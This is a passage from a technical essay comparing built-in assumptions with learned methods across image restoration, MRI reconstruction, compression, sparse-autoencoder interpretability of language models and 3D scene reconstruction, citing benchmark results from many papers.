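| HOG | 25.2 | 33.7 |
| Learned | 43.3 | 44.4 |

Parts added 8.5 points to HOG but only about 1 point to the learned features. Dropping explicit parts and taking the maximum of the learned features over 3 × 3 windows did better still, scoring 45.2. Some of the learned features already responded to things such as a cat's head or a person's face, and Girshick and colleagues proposed that they were acting as a shared set of parts. The HOG and learned-feature models aren't perfectly matched, since the former used six versions of each object and the latter three. But the difference is large enough to suggest that explicit parts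 had mostly been making up for poor features. Objects do have movable parts, but the network could already represent them, so specifying them by hand added little.

### False assumptions and the price of examples

The assumptions built into hand-designed methods explain the results of these contests. An assumption narrows down the possible answers, so a program needs fewer examples to choose among them. But if the assumption is wrong, more examples don't correct the error. Hand-designed methods therefore tend to win when data are scarce and lose when data are plentiful.

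A made-up example shows how this can mislead people. Suppose that after n training examples a structured method has an error of

0.10 + n^(−1/2)

and a learned one has an error of

2n^(−1/4)

The 0.10 is the error from the structured method's misspecification, and more data doesn't reduce it. The rest of the method's error shrinks quickly because it has little to estimate. The learned method has no such floor but improves slowly. In the last column of the table, the structured method's assumption is exactly true, so the 0.10 disappears.

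| Examples | Structured, partly false | Learned | Structured, true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 144,000 | 0.103 | 0.103 | 0.003 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.101 | 0.063 | 0.001 |

With 10,000 examples, the structured method makes about half as many errors as the learned one. Their error rates are equal near 144,000 examples, and after that the learned method keeps improving while the structured one has almost stopped. A researcher who had only 10,000 examples might reasonably conclude that structure works.

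With these formulas, reducing the floor from 0.10 to 0.01 moves the crossing from 144,000 examples to about 1.6 billion. If the assumption is true, the curves never cross, and the learned method's error is about six times the structured method's at 100 examples and 63 times at a million. However, the absolute difference shrinks from 0.53 to 0.06, so a benchmark with noisy labels might eventually fail to detect the structured method's remaining advantage.

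The exponents here are invented, and real methods don't follow such tidy curves. A learned method can also have its own floor, such as when its network is too small. But both halves of the explanation have some support in the literature. In *Priors in Deep Image Restoration and Enhancement*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2022) argue that a prior has the same effect as sampling more densely. If N examples cover a set of plausible images of size S, their density is N/S, so a prior that halves S helps as much as doubling N. This argument explains the benefit of a correct prior, but doesn't address what happens when the discarded half contains real photographs.

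Burger and colleagues came close to testing the trade-off directly. In *Image denoising with multi-layer perceptrons, part 2* (2012), they trained identical networks on 100, 1,000, 10,000 and about 1.8 million photographs. More photographs always helped, and even 10,000 gave clearly worse results than the full set. They also built part of BM3D's assumption into a network by feeding it 14 similar patches from the same picture. This network led early in training, but its lead faded. By the end, it did only slightly better than the plain network even on regular patterns, and it did worse under very heavy noise.

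DnCNN needed far less data than the multilayer perceptron that Burger and colleagues had trained on 1.8 million photographs. DnCNN's designers trained it on 400 and found that adding more made a negligible difference. It scored 29.23 on their test, compared with 28.96 for the perceptron. A likely reason is that convolution assumes noise looks the same wherever it falls in the picture, which is very nearly true in this task. Newer training methods also contributed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

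### Vision transformers against convolutional networks

If convolution is a nearly true assumption, it should hold up much better than HOG or total variation did. The vision transformer, introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), tested this. It applies the transformer, a network design from language processing, to images with as few changes as possible. It cuts a picture into patches, typically 16 × 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. In every layer, a mechanism called attention updates each patch's numbers with information from every other patch, using learned weights that depend on the patches' contents.

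The vision transformer lacks most of the assumptions built into convolution. It adds a learned label to each image patch to mark the patch's position, but at the start of training these labels contain no information about which patches are next to each other. The network has to learn the layout of a picture from examples.

The outcome depended on the amount of data. Vision transformers trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs without strong regularisation were a few percentage points less accurate than similarly sized ResNets, the standard convolutional networks, and larger transformers did worse than smaller ones. After training on Google's private collection of 303 million photographs, the best transformer reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet, ahead of the best comparable ResNet at 87.54%. The transformer's initial training also took about a quarter as much computation. Dosovitskiy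 and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias", where inductive bias means the assumptions in a network's design.

This looks like the crossing in the made-up example, with convolution as the partly false assumption, but the convolutional networks in the comparison were ResNets, a design from 2015. Researchers had since learned a good deal about building and training networks. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) presents an updated convolutional network, ConvNeXt, which performed as well as or better than Swin Transformers of similar size, including when both had trained on a larger dataset. Swin Transformers themselves restore some local structure by having attention work within small windows.

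*ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (Smith, Brock and colleagues, 2023) gives the most direct answer. Smith and colleagues trained an unchanged convolutional design, published at about the same time as the first vision transformers, on about four billion labelled images. Accuracy rose steadily with computation. All figures for training compute below are in thousands of core-hours on the same type of Google chip, and Smith and colleagues estimated those for the transformers.

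| Network | Type | Training cost | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280 | 90.45% |

With equal computation, the convolutional networks and transformers performed practically the same. The comparison was imperfect because the transformers had trained on an earlier version of the dataset, with about three billion images, and the convolutional design suited this type of chip. Still, if convolution's assumptions were false enough to matter, a performance gap should have appeared by four billion images, and none did. Smith and colleagues wrote that their result "reinforces the bitter lesson", because data and computation mattered more than the choice between two sensible designs. The result also counts against the strong reading of that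 lesson, which holds that built-in knowledge eventually limits performance.

*CoAtNet* (2021) describes a network that combines the two designs, convolution and attention. The network reached 90.88%, slightly above every result in the table. It also matched the largest transformer there with about two thirds of the computation.

Transformers became the usual choice for the largest image models anyway. Meta's DINOv3, a widely used general-purpose model from 2025, is a vision transformer with about seven billion weights, and Meta also trained smaller ConvNeXt networks to imitate it. Smith and colleagues point out that engineers can use similar transformer components for several kinds of data, such as images and text, a practical advantage that has little to do with accuracy on photographs. Engineers can therefore move away from a sound assumption because the alternative is more convenient.

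### Symmetries that hold exactly

Convolution treats every position in an image the same way, which is only approximately right for photographs. Skies are usually at the top, for example, so position carries some information. Some symmetries in physics are exact. Rotating a whole group of colliding objects always rotates their later paths by the same amount. Researchers call a network equivariant if its design guarantees this kind of behaviour.

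*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer et al., 2024) compared equivariant and ordinary transformers at predicting how rigid bodies interact, varying the network size, training length and amount of data. The equivariant networks needed fewer examples, but ordinary networks could close that gap if they trained long enough with data augmentation (here, randomly rotated copies of the examples). With the same amount of computation, the equivariant networks performed better at every level tested.

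This matches what the made-up example predicts for a true assumption, at least on the one problem and over the range they tested. It favours built-in structure more than the tie on ImageNet does, perhaps because the symmetry is exact and the answers contain no labelling errors to hide a small advantage. Augmentation's success complicates the comparison between structure and learning, because someone must know that rotation makes no difference before making the rotated copies. Zhang and colleagues similarly trained DnCNN on rotated and mirrored patches. In both cases people supplied the symmetry through the training data, which left the network free to depart from it.

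## Which parts of the old methods were kept inside learned systems?

The denoising contests between BM3D and neural networks left one thing untested. When noise is the only corruption, the forward model A leaves the image unchanged, so there is no physics for a network to keep or discard. Scanners and blurred cameras mix the pixels together, and then both terms of the classical formula matter:

‖Ax − y‖² + λR(x)

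Over the past decade, researchers replaced the penalty R with neural networks almost everywhere. They mostly kept the forward model A.

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) shows the split clearly. An MRI scanner doesn't record pixels. It records spatial frequencies, meaning how strongly the image contains wave patterns of each spacing and direction. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *SDUM*, write the forward model as

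y = M F(Sx) + n

S multiplies the image by each receiver coil's sensitivity; F is the Fourier transform, which converts pixels into frequencies; M keeps only the frequencies the scanner recorded; and n is noise. The scanner records frequencies line by line, which takes time, so hospitals would like to skip most lines and have software fill them in.

### Plug-and-play priors

Classical programs often dealt with the two terms in turn. Tekalp describes a standard method, proximal gradient descent, that repeats two steps:

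1. Move the image towards the measurement: v = x − αAᵀ(Ax − y).
2. Find a plausible image close to v, by minimising R(x) + ‖x − v‖²/2α.

In step 1, Aᵀ spreads each error in the measurement back over the pixels that contributed to it, and α sets the size of the move. Step 2 doesn't involve the scanner. *RARE* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) points out that this step is a denoising problem with v as the noisy picture.

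In 2013, Singanallur Venkatakrishnan and colleagues concluded that a program can skip the minimisation in step 2 and run any good denoiser on v instead. They called this idea "plug-and-play priors" and used BM3D as the denoiser. BM3D's corrections are not, in general, downhill steps on any penalty, so the algorithm no longer had a written prior even before neural networks were introduced. Replacing BM3D with a network such as DnCNN was then a small change, and Tekalp reports that it gave better results in less time.

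Engineers can train one denoiser on ordinary noise and reuse it for a blurred photograph, a scratched one or a scanner by changing A. But they can no longer be sure that the program is minimising a stated formula. Chan and colleagues later found conditions, including a limit on the denoiser's error, under which the loop at least settles on an answer.

### Two pixels and one number

Suppose an image has two pixels and the scanner measures only their sum, x₁ + x₂ = 10. Then (5, 5) and (9, 1) fit the measurement equally well.

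If the plug-and-play loop starts at (3, 1), the values add up to 4, which is 6 too low, so the measurement step (with α = ½) adds 3 to each pixel and gives (6, 4). Because the sum carries no information about which pixel was wrong, this step always changes both by the same amount and can never change the difference between them.

The denoiser can. One trained on smooth pictures might halve the difference between the two pixels at each step, giving (5.5, 4.5), then (5.25, 4.75), and approaching (5, 5). Another, trained on pictures whose neighbouring pixels typically differ by 8, might move the difference halfway to 8 at each step, giving (7.5, 2.5), then (8.25, 1.75), and approaching (9, 1).

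Anyone can add up the two pixels and confirm that the misfit is zero, without knowing anything about the denoiser. This check can't verify the difference between the pixels, because the measurement contains no information about it. The learned prior alone determines the choice between (5, 5) and (9, 1). Measuring the first pixel separately would test that choice, but the purpose of a fast scan is to avoid that extra measurement.

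A classical program would also have had to guess, but a person could see that it chose (5, 5) because the squared-difference penalty is 0 for that answer and 64 for (9, 1). In the hybrid, the reason is spread over the weights of a network. The forward model, the measurement and the misfit between them remain transparent, so a reader can verify that the image is compatible with the scan, but can't tell from them why the program picked it over the other compatible images.

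### Unrolled networks

Plug-and-play methods train the denoiser separately from the loop that uses it. Unrolling trains the whole loop. It began with sparse coding. Given a patch x and a dictionary D, a standard algorithm called ISTA finds the coefficients a by repeating

a ← shrink(a + αDᵀ(x − Da))

where "shrink" moves every number towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the small ones to exactly zero. With a threshold of 1, for instance, 3 becomes 2 and 0.4 becomes 0.

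In 2010, Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun noticed that the step ISTA repeats looks like a layer of a neural network. They rewrote it as a ← shrink(Wx + Sa), which is the same calculation if W = αDᵀ and S = I − αDᵀD. They then fixed the number of repetitions, treated each one as a layer, and trained W, S and the thresholds to make the final output accurate. The resulting network, LISTA, needed far fewer repetitions than ISTA, but the trained W and S no longer had to match the dictionary D.

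MRI researchers were more selective about what they let training change. According to Liu and colleagues, the first variational networks for MRI learned the filters and shrinkage functions inside an unrolled algorithm, much as TNRD did for denoising. Later designs put a full convolutional network in that place. Arguello, Tinaz and colleagues (2026), in *MosaicMRI*, give the update for a widely used version, E2E-VarNet:

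kₜ₊₁ = kₜ − μₜM(kₜ − y) + G(kₜ)

Here kₜ is the current estimate of all the frequencies. The middle term pulls the recorded frequencies back towards their measured values, and the network G computes changes to every frequency, including those the scanner skipped. A typical system repeats this about a dozen times, and training adjusts every copy of G together.

Each network G therefore learns to correct the errors that arise at its own place in the sequence, but this also makes the system more dependent on its training conditions. *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025) lists different undersampling patterns and rates as a difficulty for such networks. Training these networks also takes a lot of memory, because the program must store the intermediate results of every repetition.

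These networks can retain less physics than their diagrams suggest. Wang and colleagues re-estimate the coil sensitivities S with a network at every stage, because noise and patient movement degrade the usual estimates. Their method also learns how much weight to give each recorded frequency. The step size μₜ is learned too, so training can weaken the physics step until it does almost nothing. Safari, Parikh and colleagues (2026), in *Prior-Guided Physics-Informed Deep Learning for Fast 4D MRI Reconstruction*, ran an E2E-VarNet on scans that lacked the fully recorded central frequencies it was designed for. Its final data-consistency weight was −0.004. Computing the misfit showed that its images did not match even the data it had received, although a reader of its equations would have expected them to.

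Some of the old image statistics survive in a weaker form. Lu and colleagues list more than a dozen restoration networks from 2017 to 2023 that use wavelets, a classical way of splitting an image into coarse and fine detail. Most of these feed the split image to a network without enforcing the classical assumption that most of the fine-detail values are close to zero. Other designs also drop the wavelets. *Deep learning-based reconstruction for three-dimensional volumetric brain MRI* describes Adaptive-CS-Network, which keeps the repeated steps of an older MRI method but replaces its wavelets with a learned transform, because people had found it hard to choose the best transform by hand.

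### Diffusion models as priors

A diffusion model generates pictures by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time. It can serve as a prior because of a result known as Tweedie's formula. If D(x) is the output of the best possible denoiser for a picture x with noise of variance σ², then

∇ log p(x) = (D(x) − x)/σ²

The left side is the score, the direction in which a noisy picture's probability increases fastest. Dividing a denoiser's correction by the noise variance therefore gives the slope of the prior, even without an explicit formula for the prior.

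Bayes' rule turns this into a method for restoring images. Because the probabilities multiply, their logarithms add, and so do the slopes:

posterior score = measurement score + prior score

The measurement score is Aᵀ(y − Ax)/σ², where σ² is now the variance of the measurement noise. In the two-pixel example, at (3, 1) with σ = 1, it equals (6, 6), which pushes both pixels equally. The network supplies the prior score, which provides any push that changes the difference between the pixels.

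The scanner's physics applies to clean images, but the picture is still noisy partway through the process. Diffusion posterior sampling therefore uses the network to estimate the clean image, calculates how far that estimate is from fitting the scan, and passes the correction back through the network. This means that even the measurement term depends on the network during the process, though the finished image can still be checked against the scan as usual. Tekalp notes that the method often takes hundreds of these passes per image.

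Running the method several times with different starting noise gives several answers. Elad and colleagues see this as a way to show the uncertainty in restoration problems, which was not visible when older programs returned a single image. For two pixels, some runs would end near (5, 5) and others near (9, 1). But the share of runs that end near each answer also depends on the learned prior.

In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Glaszner and Zach (2025) trained diffusion models on 30,000 photographs of celebrities' faces and used them as priors to reconstruct simulated MRI and CT scans. The face models consistently did better than models trained on medical scans when the medical models had not seen that kind of scan in training, such as brains for a model trained on knees. The differences between neighbouring pixels follow very similar distributions in faces and knees, even though the whole images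 look nothing alike. Researchers once tried to write these same statistics into Markov random fields. When Glaszner and Zach gave the measurements very little weight, faces began to appear in the reconstructed scans.

When the forward model A is unknown, engineers leave it out. An old photograph, for example, may have unknown blur and noise and several rounds of compression. Tekalp describes methods that handle such pictures by training extra layers on pairs of damaged and clean images, without a forward model. These methods are single-purpose, whereas a diffusion prior with an explicit A can switch from one kind of damage to another without retraining.

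### Networks with and without the physics

A network could in principle learn the scanner's physics from examples. *Foundation Models for Medical Imaging* (2026) names AUTOMAP and iRadonMap as systems that learn to invert the measurement without being given the forward model. This is an inefficient way to learn a known formula. Connecting each of 256 × 256 frequencies to each of 256 × 256 pixels takes about 4.3 billion weights, but the Fourier transform can be written in one line.

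The more common alternative is to convert the incomplete frequencies into a flawed picture with the known formula and then clean it up with an ordinary network. The fastMRI challenges, which Facebook and New York University organised around a large public collection of raw scans, compared this approach with unrolling. *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2020) reports that the organisers supplied a clean-up network called a U-Net as the 2019 baseline, that variational and cascading networks won that year, and that the 2020 baseline was an E2E-VarNet. The 2020 contest used 7,299 brain scans and drew 19 submissions from eight groups. Among the finalists, one team unrolled an algorithm for 10 iterations and another for 12, while a third, AIRS Medical, enforced agreement with the measurement at every layer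 of a network with 200 million weights.

Arguello and colleagues ran a newer comparison on scans of joints and spines. The scanner data were cut to an eighth of the usual lines, and all the networks trained on the same 2,166 scans:

| Method | Physics inside the network | Quality (decibels) |
|---|---|---|
| E2E-VarNet | Yes | 38.57 |
| U-Net | No | 37.44 |
| Vision transformer | No | 36.61 |

E2E-VarNet had about 12% less error than the U-Net. With a quarter of the lines, it reached 41.62 decibels, compared with 32.34 for a classical method, so the learned part contributed much more to the overall improvement than the physics did.

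The physics can give a smaller advantage. In simulated scans of a breathing patient with a tenth of the data, Liu and colleagues measured 38.46 decibels for a clean-up network and 38.80 for a hybrid that used a learned denoiser. A hybrid whose prior was trained without any complete scans scored 38.77, which matters in practice because nobody can record a complete scan of a moving body.

In these comparisons, the networks without the physics came close to those with it but did not match them. The training sets were far smaller than the four billion images used to compare convolutional networks with transformers, so the two might tie at a larger scale. But if the forward model is accurate, a network that has to learn it can at best match one that has it built in.

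The hybrids also improve with scale. Wang and colleagues enlarged their unrolled network from one stage to 18 and found that quality rose almost in proportion to the logarithm of the number of weights. Training on all of the data instead of 40% raised quality from 32.72 to 33.18 decibels. One version of the network led all four tracks of a 2025 heart-imaging contest, which included children and hospitals absent from the training data. Here, built-in physics did not cause the plateau that Sutton predicts for methods that build in human knowledge.

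Physics plus a learned prior is still not enough when the scan collects very little data. Safari and colleagues reconstructed three-dimensional images from about half a second of scanning. From that data alone, their unrolled network had 8.2% more error than a classical method. Giving the network an image from the first 30 seconds of the same patient's scan cut its error by 31.8%. In the two-pixel example, the earlier image is like an earlier measurement of the difference, which is much better than a guess based on other people.

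### Invented detail

Average scores are a poor guide to what a learned prior adds to a particular image. The fastMRI organisers found that many of the best-scoring networks in 2020 had hallucinated realistic features that weren't in the patient. *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024) stresses that the standard similarity score did not reflect these false features, and that some of them made abnormal structures look normal.

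Some of the detail that networks invent contradicts the measurement. Arguello and colleagues tested a generative model trained without a data-consistency objective. Its pictures looked excellent but scored only about 33 decibels, close to the classical method, and the researchers attribute the low score to invented detail that didn't match the scan. A misfit check would expose such errors, but it would miss a small tumour that a network had smoothed away in frequencies the scanner never recorded, just as the sum of two pixels can't distinguish (9, 1) from (5, 5).

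Classical priors filled the same gaps, but their errors tended to be recognizable. A radiologist who sees flat steps across a smooth organ can suspect the software. A well-trained network fills the gaps with something that looks like anatomy, which makes its errors harder to notice, though they are rarer.

Developers can use extra measurements to test the prior. Safari and colleagues withheld 12% of the recorded frequency points from every method and scored how well each method predicted them. Without retraining, their network matched the best methods on abdominal scans from another scanner, but on thigh scans its images had 31.5% more error than those of a classical method given the same earlier image. The network could keep its forward model for the new anatomy, but its learned part needed new examples. After training on thighs, it had the lowest error on the withheld data.

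### What hospital scanners use

Commercial products are more mixed than the contest results suggest. *Recent trends in scientific research in chest radiology* classifies Siemens's Deep Resolve Boost, Philips's SmartSpeed AI and United Imaging's DeepRecon as driven by physics. It lists GE HealthCare's AIR Recon DL and Canon's AiCE as post-processing, which cleans up images after reconstruction.

*Deep Learning Reconstruction of Diffusion-weighted MRI Enables Shorter Examination Times* (Almansour, Brendel and colleagues, 2026) describes a Siemens system that runs 17 unrolled iterations. The first six only fill in missing data consistently with the measurement, and the remaining 11 add a learned network that removes noise. A separate network, Deep Resolve Sharp, then increases the resolution of the finished image. The published description includes no comparison with the raw data after that,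 so the last stage of this physics-based pipeline can add detail that is never checked against the measurement.

The same study simulated shorter head and neck scans for 30 patients by discarding some of the repeated measurements. Scan time fell by 67% on one type of scanner and by up to 55% on others, and three readers found no significant difference in image quality or diagnostic confidence. With so few patients, the study could easily have missed rare errors. *The scientific evidence of commercial AI products for MRI acceleration*, a systematic review, found 12 studies of products that fill in missing raw data. It rated the evidence as high in one, medium in ten and low in one.

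A company that can build the physics of measurement into its network may still sell a product that leaves it out, as AIRS Medical did. Its 2020 contest entry enforced consistency with the measured data at every layer. Its commercial product, SwiftMR, works on finished images in the standard hospital file format, according to *Examining the Effect of Deep Learning-Based Image Reconstruction*. This lets it run with any maker's scanner. Finished images are also easier to get than raw data, though raw data would allow a better check.

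### Compression standards

Image and video compression kept hand-designed methods for a different reason. The JPEG standard of 1992 cuts a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 fixed wave patterns. It then rounds the amount of each pattern, most coarsely for the finest patterns. The assumptions are that most blocks are fairly smooth and that people rarely notice small errors in fine detail. Video standards such as H.264 and its successors also predict each block from other frames and store only the difference.

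Learned compression jointly trains an encoder, a decoder and a model of which values are likely. In 2018, David Minnen, Johannes Ballé and George Toderici presented a learned method that beat BPG, a leading hand-designed image format, on two common measures of quality. Yet phones, televisions and browsers went on using the older standards. Reading a compressed file requires a matching decoder, and billions of devices already contain decoders for the old formats, often as dedicated circuits. Learned decoders also tend to need far more arithmetic per pixel. They can even fail when the encoding and decoding chips round numbers differently, because the decoder must calculate the same probabilities as the encoder to read the file.

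Compression standards mostly specify the decoder and leave companies free to improve the encoder. Engineers can use learned methods to allocate bits, and old televisions can still decode the output. A fully learned international standard for still images, JPEG AI, arrived in 2025, but it has to compete with more than thirty years of installed software. The survival of the old formats is good evidence of how hard it is to switch, but weak evidence that anyone would design them the same way today.

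### Sparse coding as a way to read networks

Sparse coding is no longer a standard method for image restoration, but researchers now use it to analyse neural networks. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Each number is hard to interpret because it responds to several unrelated things. Researchers suspected that models store more concepts than they have numbers by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations and using only a few concepts at a time. Olshausen and Field made nearly the same assumption about image patches.

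A sparse autoencoder applies it. Given activations h, it calculates

f = max(0, Wh + b)
ĥ = Df + c

and training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ f. The columns of D are the dictionary, and f states how strongly each entry is active. The penalty pushes most of f to zero. The main change from classical sparse coding is that a single learned layer finds the coefficients in one go, much like the first step of LISTA. People then look at the texts that activate an entry most strongly and try to name it.

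Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a very small language model in 2023, and in 2024 it extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers set this feature to a high value, the model brought the bridge into unrelated conversations, so the feature affected the model's behaviour.

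The dictionary leaves out a good deal. In 2024, OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. Replacing GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions reduced performance to roughly that of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. The features also depend on the random starting point. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found in 2025 that two sparse autoencoders trained on the same data from Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their features. The overlap should have been much greater if the dictionary were simply the model's own list of concepts.

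Practical tests in 2025 were discouraging as well. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers built on sparse features with simpler ones built directly on the activations, and found no consistent advantage for the sparse features across 113 datasets. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that simple linear classifiers on the activations detected harmful requests better than sparse features did, especially when the kind of request was unfamiliar. The team then made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues explained that the team was also moving away from trying to reverse-engineer networks fully. Jack Lindsey announced a similar change for Anthropic's team in December 2026.

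Kenny Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that these tests measured the wrong thing. Someone who already knows the concept they want can train a classifier for it directly, but a sparse autoencoder may still help a researcher who doesn't know what to look for by proposing candidates. This seems right, though a list of candidates is far from a readable account of the model. The assumption that a network's concepts are sparse directions may also be partly false. If so, a bigger dictionary would not fix the problem, just as more photographs could not fix total variation.

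## Is explicit 3D geometry now being replaced in the same way?

In the MRI comparisons, networks without built-in physics had only a few thousand scans to learn from. Camera geometry is about as exact as a scanner's physics, so it should survive scaling if true assumptions do. But it faces a harder test, because video is plentiful and since 2023 researchers have trained networks on up to millions of scenes to do what explicit geometry used to do.

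### From photographs to a 3D scene

Structure from motion means working out where each camera stood, and the 3D shape of the scene, from a set of ordinary photographs. The standard program, COLMAP, takes five steps:

1. Find distinctive points in every photograph, usually with SIFT.
2. Match points that look alike in different photographs, and discard matches that no single camera movement could explain.
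3. Estimate the cameras' positions and directions, starting from two photographs and adding the others one at a time.
4. Triangulate, which means placing each matched point where the lines of sight from the cameras meet.
5. Refine all the cameras and points together, a step known as bundle adjustment.

*Global Structure-from-Motion Meets Feedforward Reconstruction* (Pan, Schönberger and Pollefeys, 2026) describes SIFT as still the standard choice for finding matches, although Sutton included it among the methods he called discarded.

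Triangulation is simple arithmetic. Suppose a lamp appears 300 pixels right of the image centre in a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. In an identical camera one metre to the right, facing the same way, it appears at 200 pixels. The lamp has shifted by 100 pixels, so its depth is 1,000 × 1 / 100 = 10 metres. If the program misreads the second position as 199, it gets 9.9 metres. The two measurements can't reveal the mistake, because a lamp at 9.9 metres fits both. A third camera, another metre to the right, would reveal it, because a lamp at 9.9 metres would appear there at 98 pixels and the real one appears at 100.

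Bundle adjustment shrinks gaps like this one across the whole set of photographs. In the notation of *VGGTFace* (2025), slightly simplified, it minimises

Σ vᵢⱼ ‖π(Cᵢ, pⱼ) − qᵢⱼ‖²

where Cᵢ is the position, direction and lens settings of camera i, pⱼ is the 3D position of point j, π calculates where that point should appear in the photograph, qᵢⱼ is where it does appear, and vᵢⱼ is 1 for a valid match and 0 otherwise. This is the measurement term from image restoration with no prior beside it.

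The geometry is sound, so most failures come from the pipeline's other assumptions. Blank walls have nothing to match. If the camera turns without moving, there is no shift from which to calculate depth. The program can mistake two identical sides of a building for one and fold the building onto itself. Moving people and cars break the assumption that the scene is still. *Deep Bundle Adjustment* (2026) adds that the last step depends on a good starting guess and hand-tuned rules.

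### Networks that predict the scene in one pass

Learned parts entered the pipeline gradually, first as replacements for SIFT and for the matching step. DUSt3R, which researchers at Naver Labs Europe released in late 2023, went much further. It takes two photographs and predicts a 3D position for every pixel, without any camera information. A short calculation then recovers the camera parameters from those positions. Given more than two photographs, DUSt3R has to process them in pairs and then align the results.

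*VGGT* (2025) removed that alignment step. Its network is a transformer from Oxford and Meta with very few built-in assumptions about 3D. It takes up to hundreds of photographs and predicts all the cameras, depths and 3D points in under a second. Researchers call such networks feed-forward because they make a single pass instead of repeatedly improving an answer for each scene.

This approach also scales. In *VGGT-Ω*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained versions of the model with 0.2 to 10 billion weights on a few thousand to two million scenes. Accuracy rose steadily with both model size and the number of scenes. Going from the smallest dataset to the largest cut the average error in the predicted 3D points from 0.275 to 0.073, with no sign of a plateau.

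The hardest test for VGGT-Ω was Sintel, an animated film full of moving characters. The usual score for camera accuracy runs from 0 to 100, and its strict version credits only estimates with errors below 3°. On the strict version, MegaSaM, a hybrid that combines learned depth estimates with bundle adjustment, scored 22.5, ahead of the original VGGT at 15.0. VGGT-Ω scored 40.0 and ran 50 times faster than MegaSaM. Handling moving objects requires an assumption about how things move, and hand-written assumptions had been brittle, so it makes sense that a learned one would do better here.

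Training, however, relied heavily on explicit geometry. To get labelled examples, Wang and colleagues started with about 40 million videos and used a vision-language model to select the 10% that looked easiest to reconstruct. They then masked people and cars, matched points with SIFT and several learned methods, and ran COLMAP's bundle adjustment. Strict filtering left 0.8 million videos. Most of the other training data came from existing collections, many of them computer-generated scenes whose geometry is known exactly. The team recommends a mix of about 80% synthetic data. The training objective also uses the camera model to convert predicted depths into 3D points before measuring their error.

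VGGT-Ω therefore learned much of its geometry from programs that people had written. As with Rogers's language models, the human knowledge came in through the data. The network trained on COLMAP's results for videos where COLMAP works well, and it learned to handle videos where COLMAP fails.

### Where bundle adjustment still adds accuracy

Wang and colleagues' main comparison includes no purely classical program, but Meza, Oswald and Sattler (2026) include one in *Benchmarking Efficient & Effective Camera Pose Estimation Strategies for Novel View Synthesis*. They used 25 indoor and outdoor scenes whose true camera positions are known to the millimetre, and counted how many cameras each method placed correctly. GLOMAP is related to COLMAP but runs faster and estimates all the cameras at once.

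| Method | Within 1° and 5 cm | Within 5° and 10 cm | Seconds per scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGT (March 2025) | 10.8% | 44.3% | 2.1 |
| Depth Anything 3 (November 2025) | 47.2% | 78.4% | 2.5 |
| VGGT-Ω (May 2026) | 55.5% | 84.6% | 2.0 |
| COLMAP | 77.4% | 83.1% | 88 |
| GLOMAP | 77.3% | 83.4% | 65 |

COLMAP tends to be either very accurate or badly wrong, while VGGT-Ω is roughly right almost everywhere. Of the cameras that COLMAP placed within the loose limits, 93% were also within the strict ones, compared with 66% for VGGT-Ω. *ORBIT++* (2026) found a similar pattern in clips taken from 360° video. COLMAP failed completely on some clips, but the feed-forward networks tested, which did not include VGGT-Ω, rarely traced the camera's path as closely as methods with bundle adjustment.

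These scenes favour the classical programs because the photographs overlap well and the lighting is steady. Even so, the best network went from 11% to 55% on the strict test in fourteen months, and one more gain of that size would put it ahead. The last few centimetres of accuracy may be harder to gain. Pan and colleagues point out that memory limits force these networks to use small versions of the photographs, and a network that makes a single pass cannot detect and correct its own errors. According to Wang and colleagues, bundle adjustment gets camera angles right to a few hundredths of a degree in good conditions. For comparison, one pixel in the lamp example covers about 0.06°.

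Errors of that size matter when a program uses the cameras to build a model of the scene and draw it from new viewpoints. Meza and colleagues compared such drawings with real photographs of nine scenes. Cameras from VGGT-Ω averaged 21.7 decibels after half a minute of computing, and cameras from COLMAP averaged 27.6 after 14 minutes. Refining VGGT-Ω's cameras by bundle adjustment raised their average to 28.1 in about six minutes and beat every COLMAP setting on eight of the nine scenes.

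The combination can also fail. On a different set of 21 scenes, with an older network providing the initial estimate, refinement beat COLMAP on only ten. On a ballroom scene, it reached 14.3 decibels, compared with 23.1 for COLMAP's best run, presumably because the network's estimate was too inaccurate for bundle adjustment to correct.

Pan and colleagues built a more careful hybrid called GLUEMAP. It runs a feed-forward network on small groups of overlapping photographs, merges the groups with classical formulas, and finishes with bundle adjustment on both SIFT matches and matches from the network. It handles tens of thousands of photographs, whereas the networks alone run out of memory at several hundred to about a thousand. It also had the best average rank on all five datasets the team tested. *BA-T* (2026) instead rebuilds the repeated corrections of bundle adjustment as steps inside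 a transformer, much as unrolled networks did for MRI.

Engineers who need precision still use the older program, COLMAP. *GASE* (2026), a system that turns real places into simulations for training robots, kept COLMAP after finding VGGT and two of its successors faster but less precise. *Refin3R* (November 2026) still listed poor agreement between views as a weakness of feed-forward networks, especially on unfamiliar kinds of scene.

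Feed-forward networks also produce outputs that people can check. VGGT-Ω outputs cameras and depths, so anyone can project its points into the other photographs and measure the gaps, as in the lamp example. Like the misfit check in MRI, this tests only what the measurements determine, so a wrong depth on a blank white wall would pass.

### Gaussian splatting and neural radiance fields

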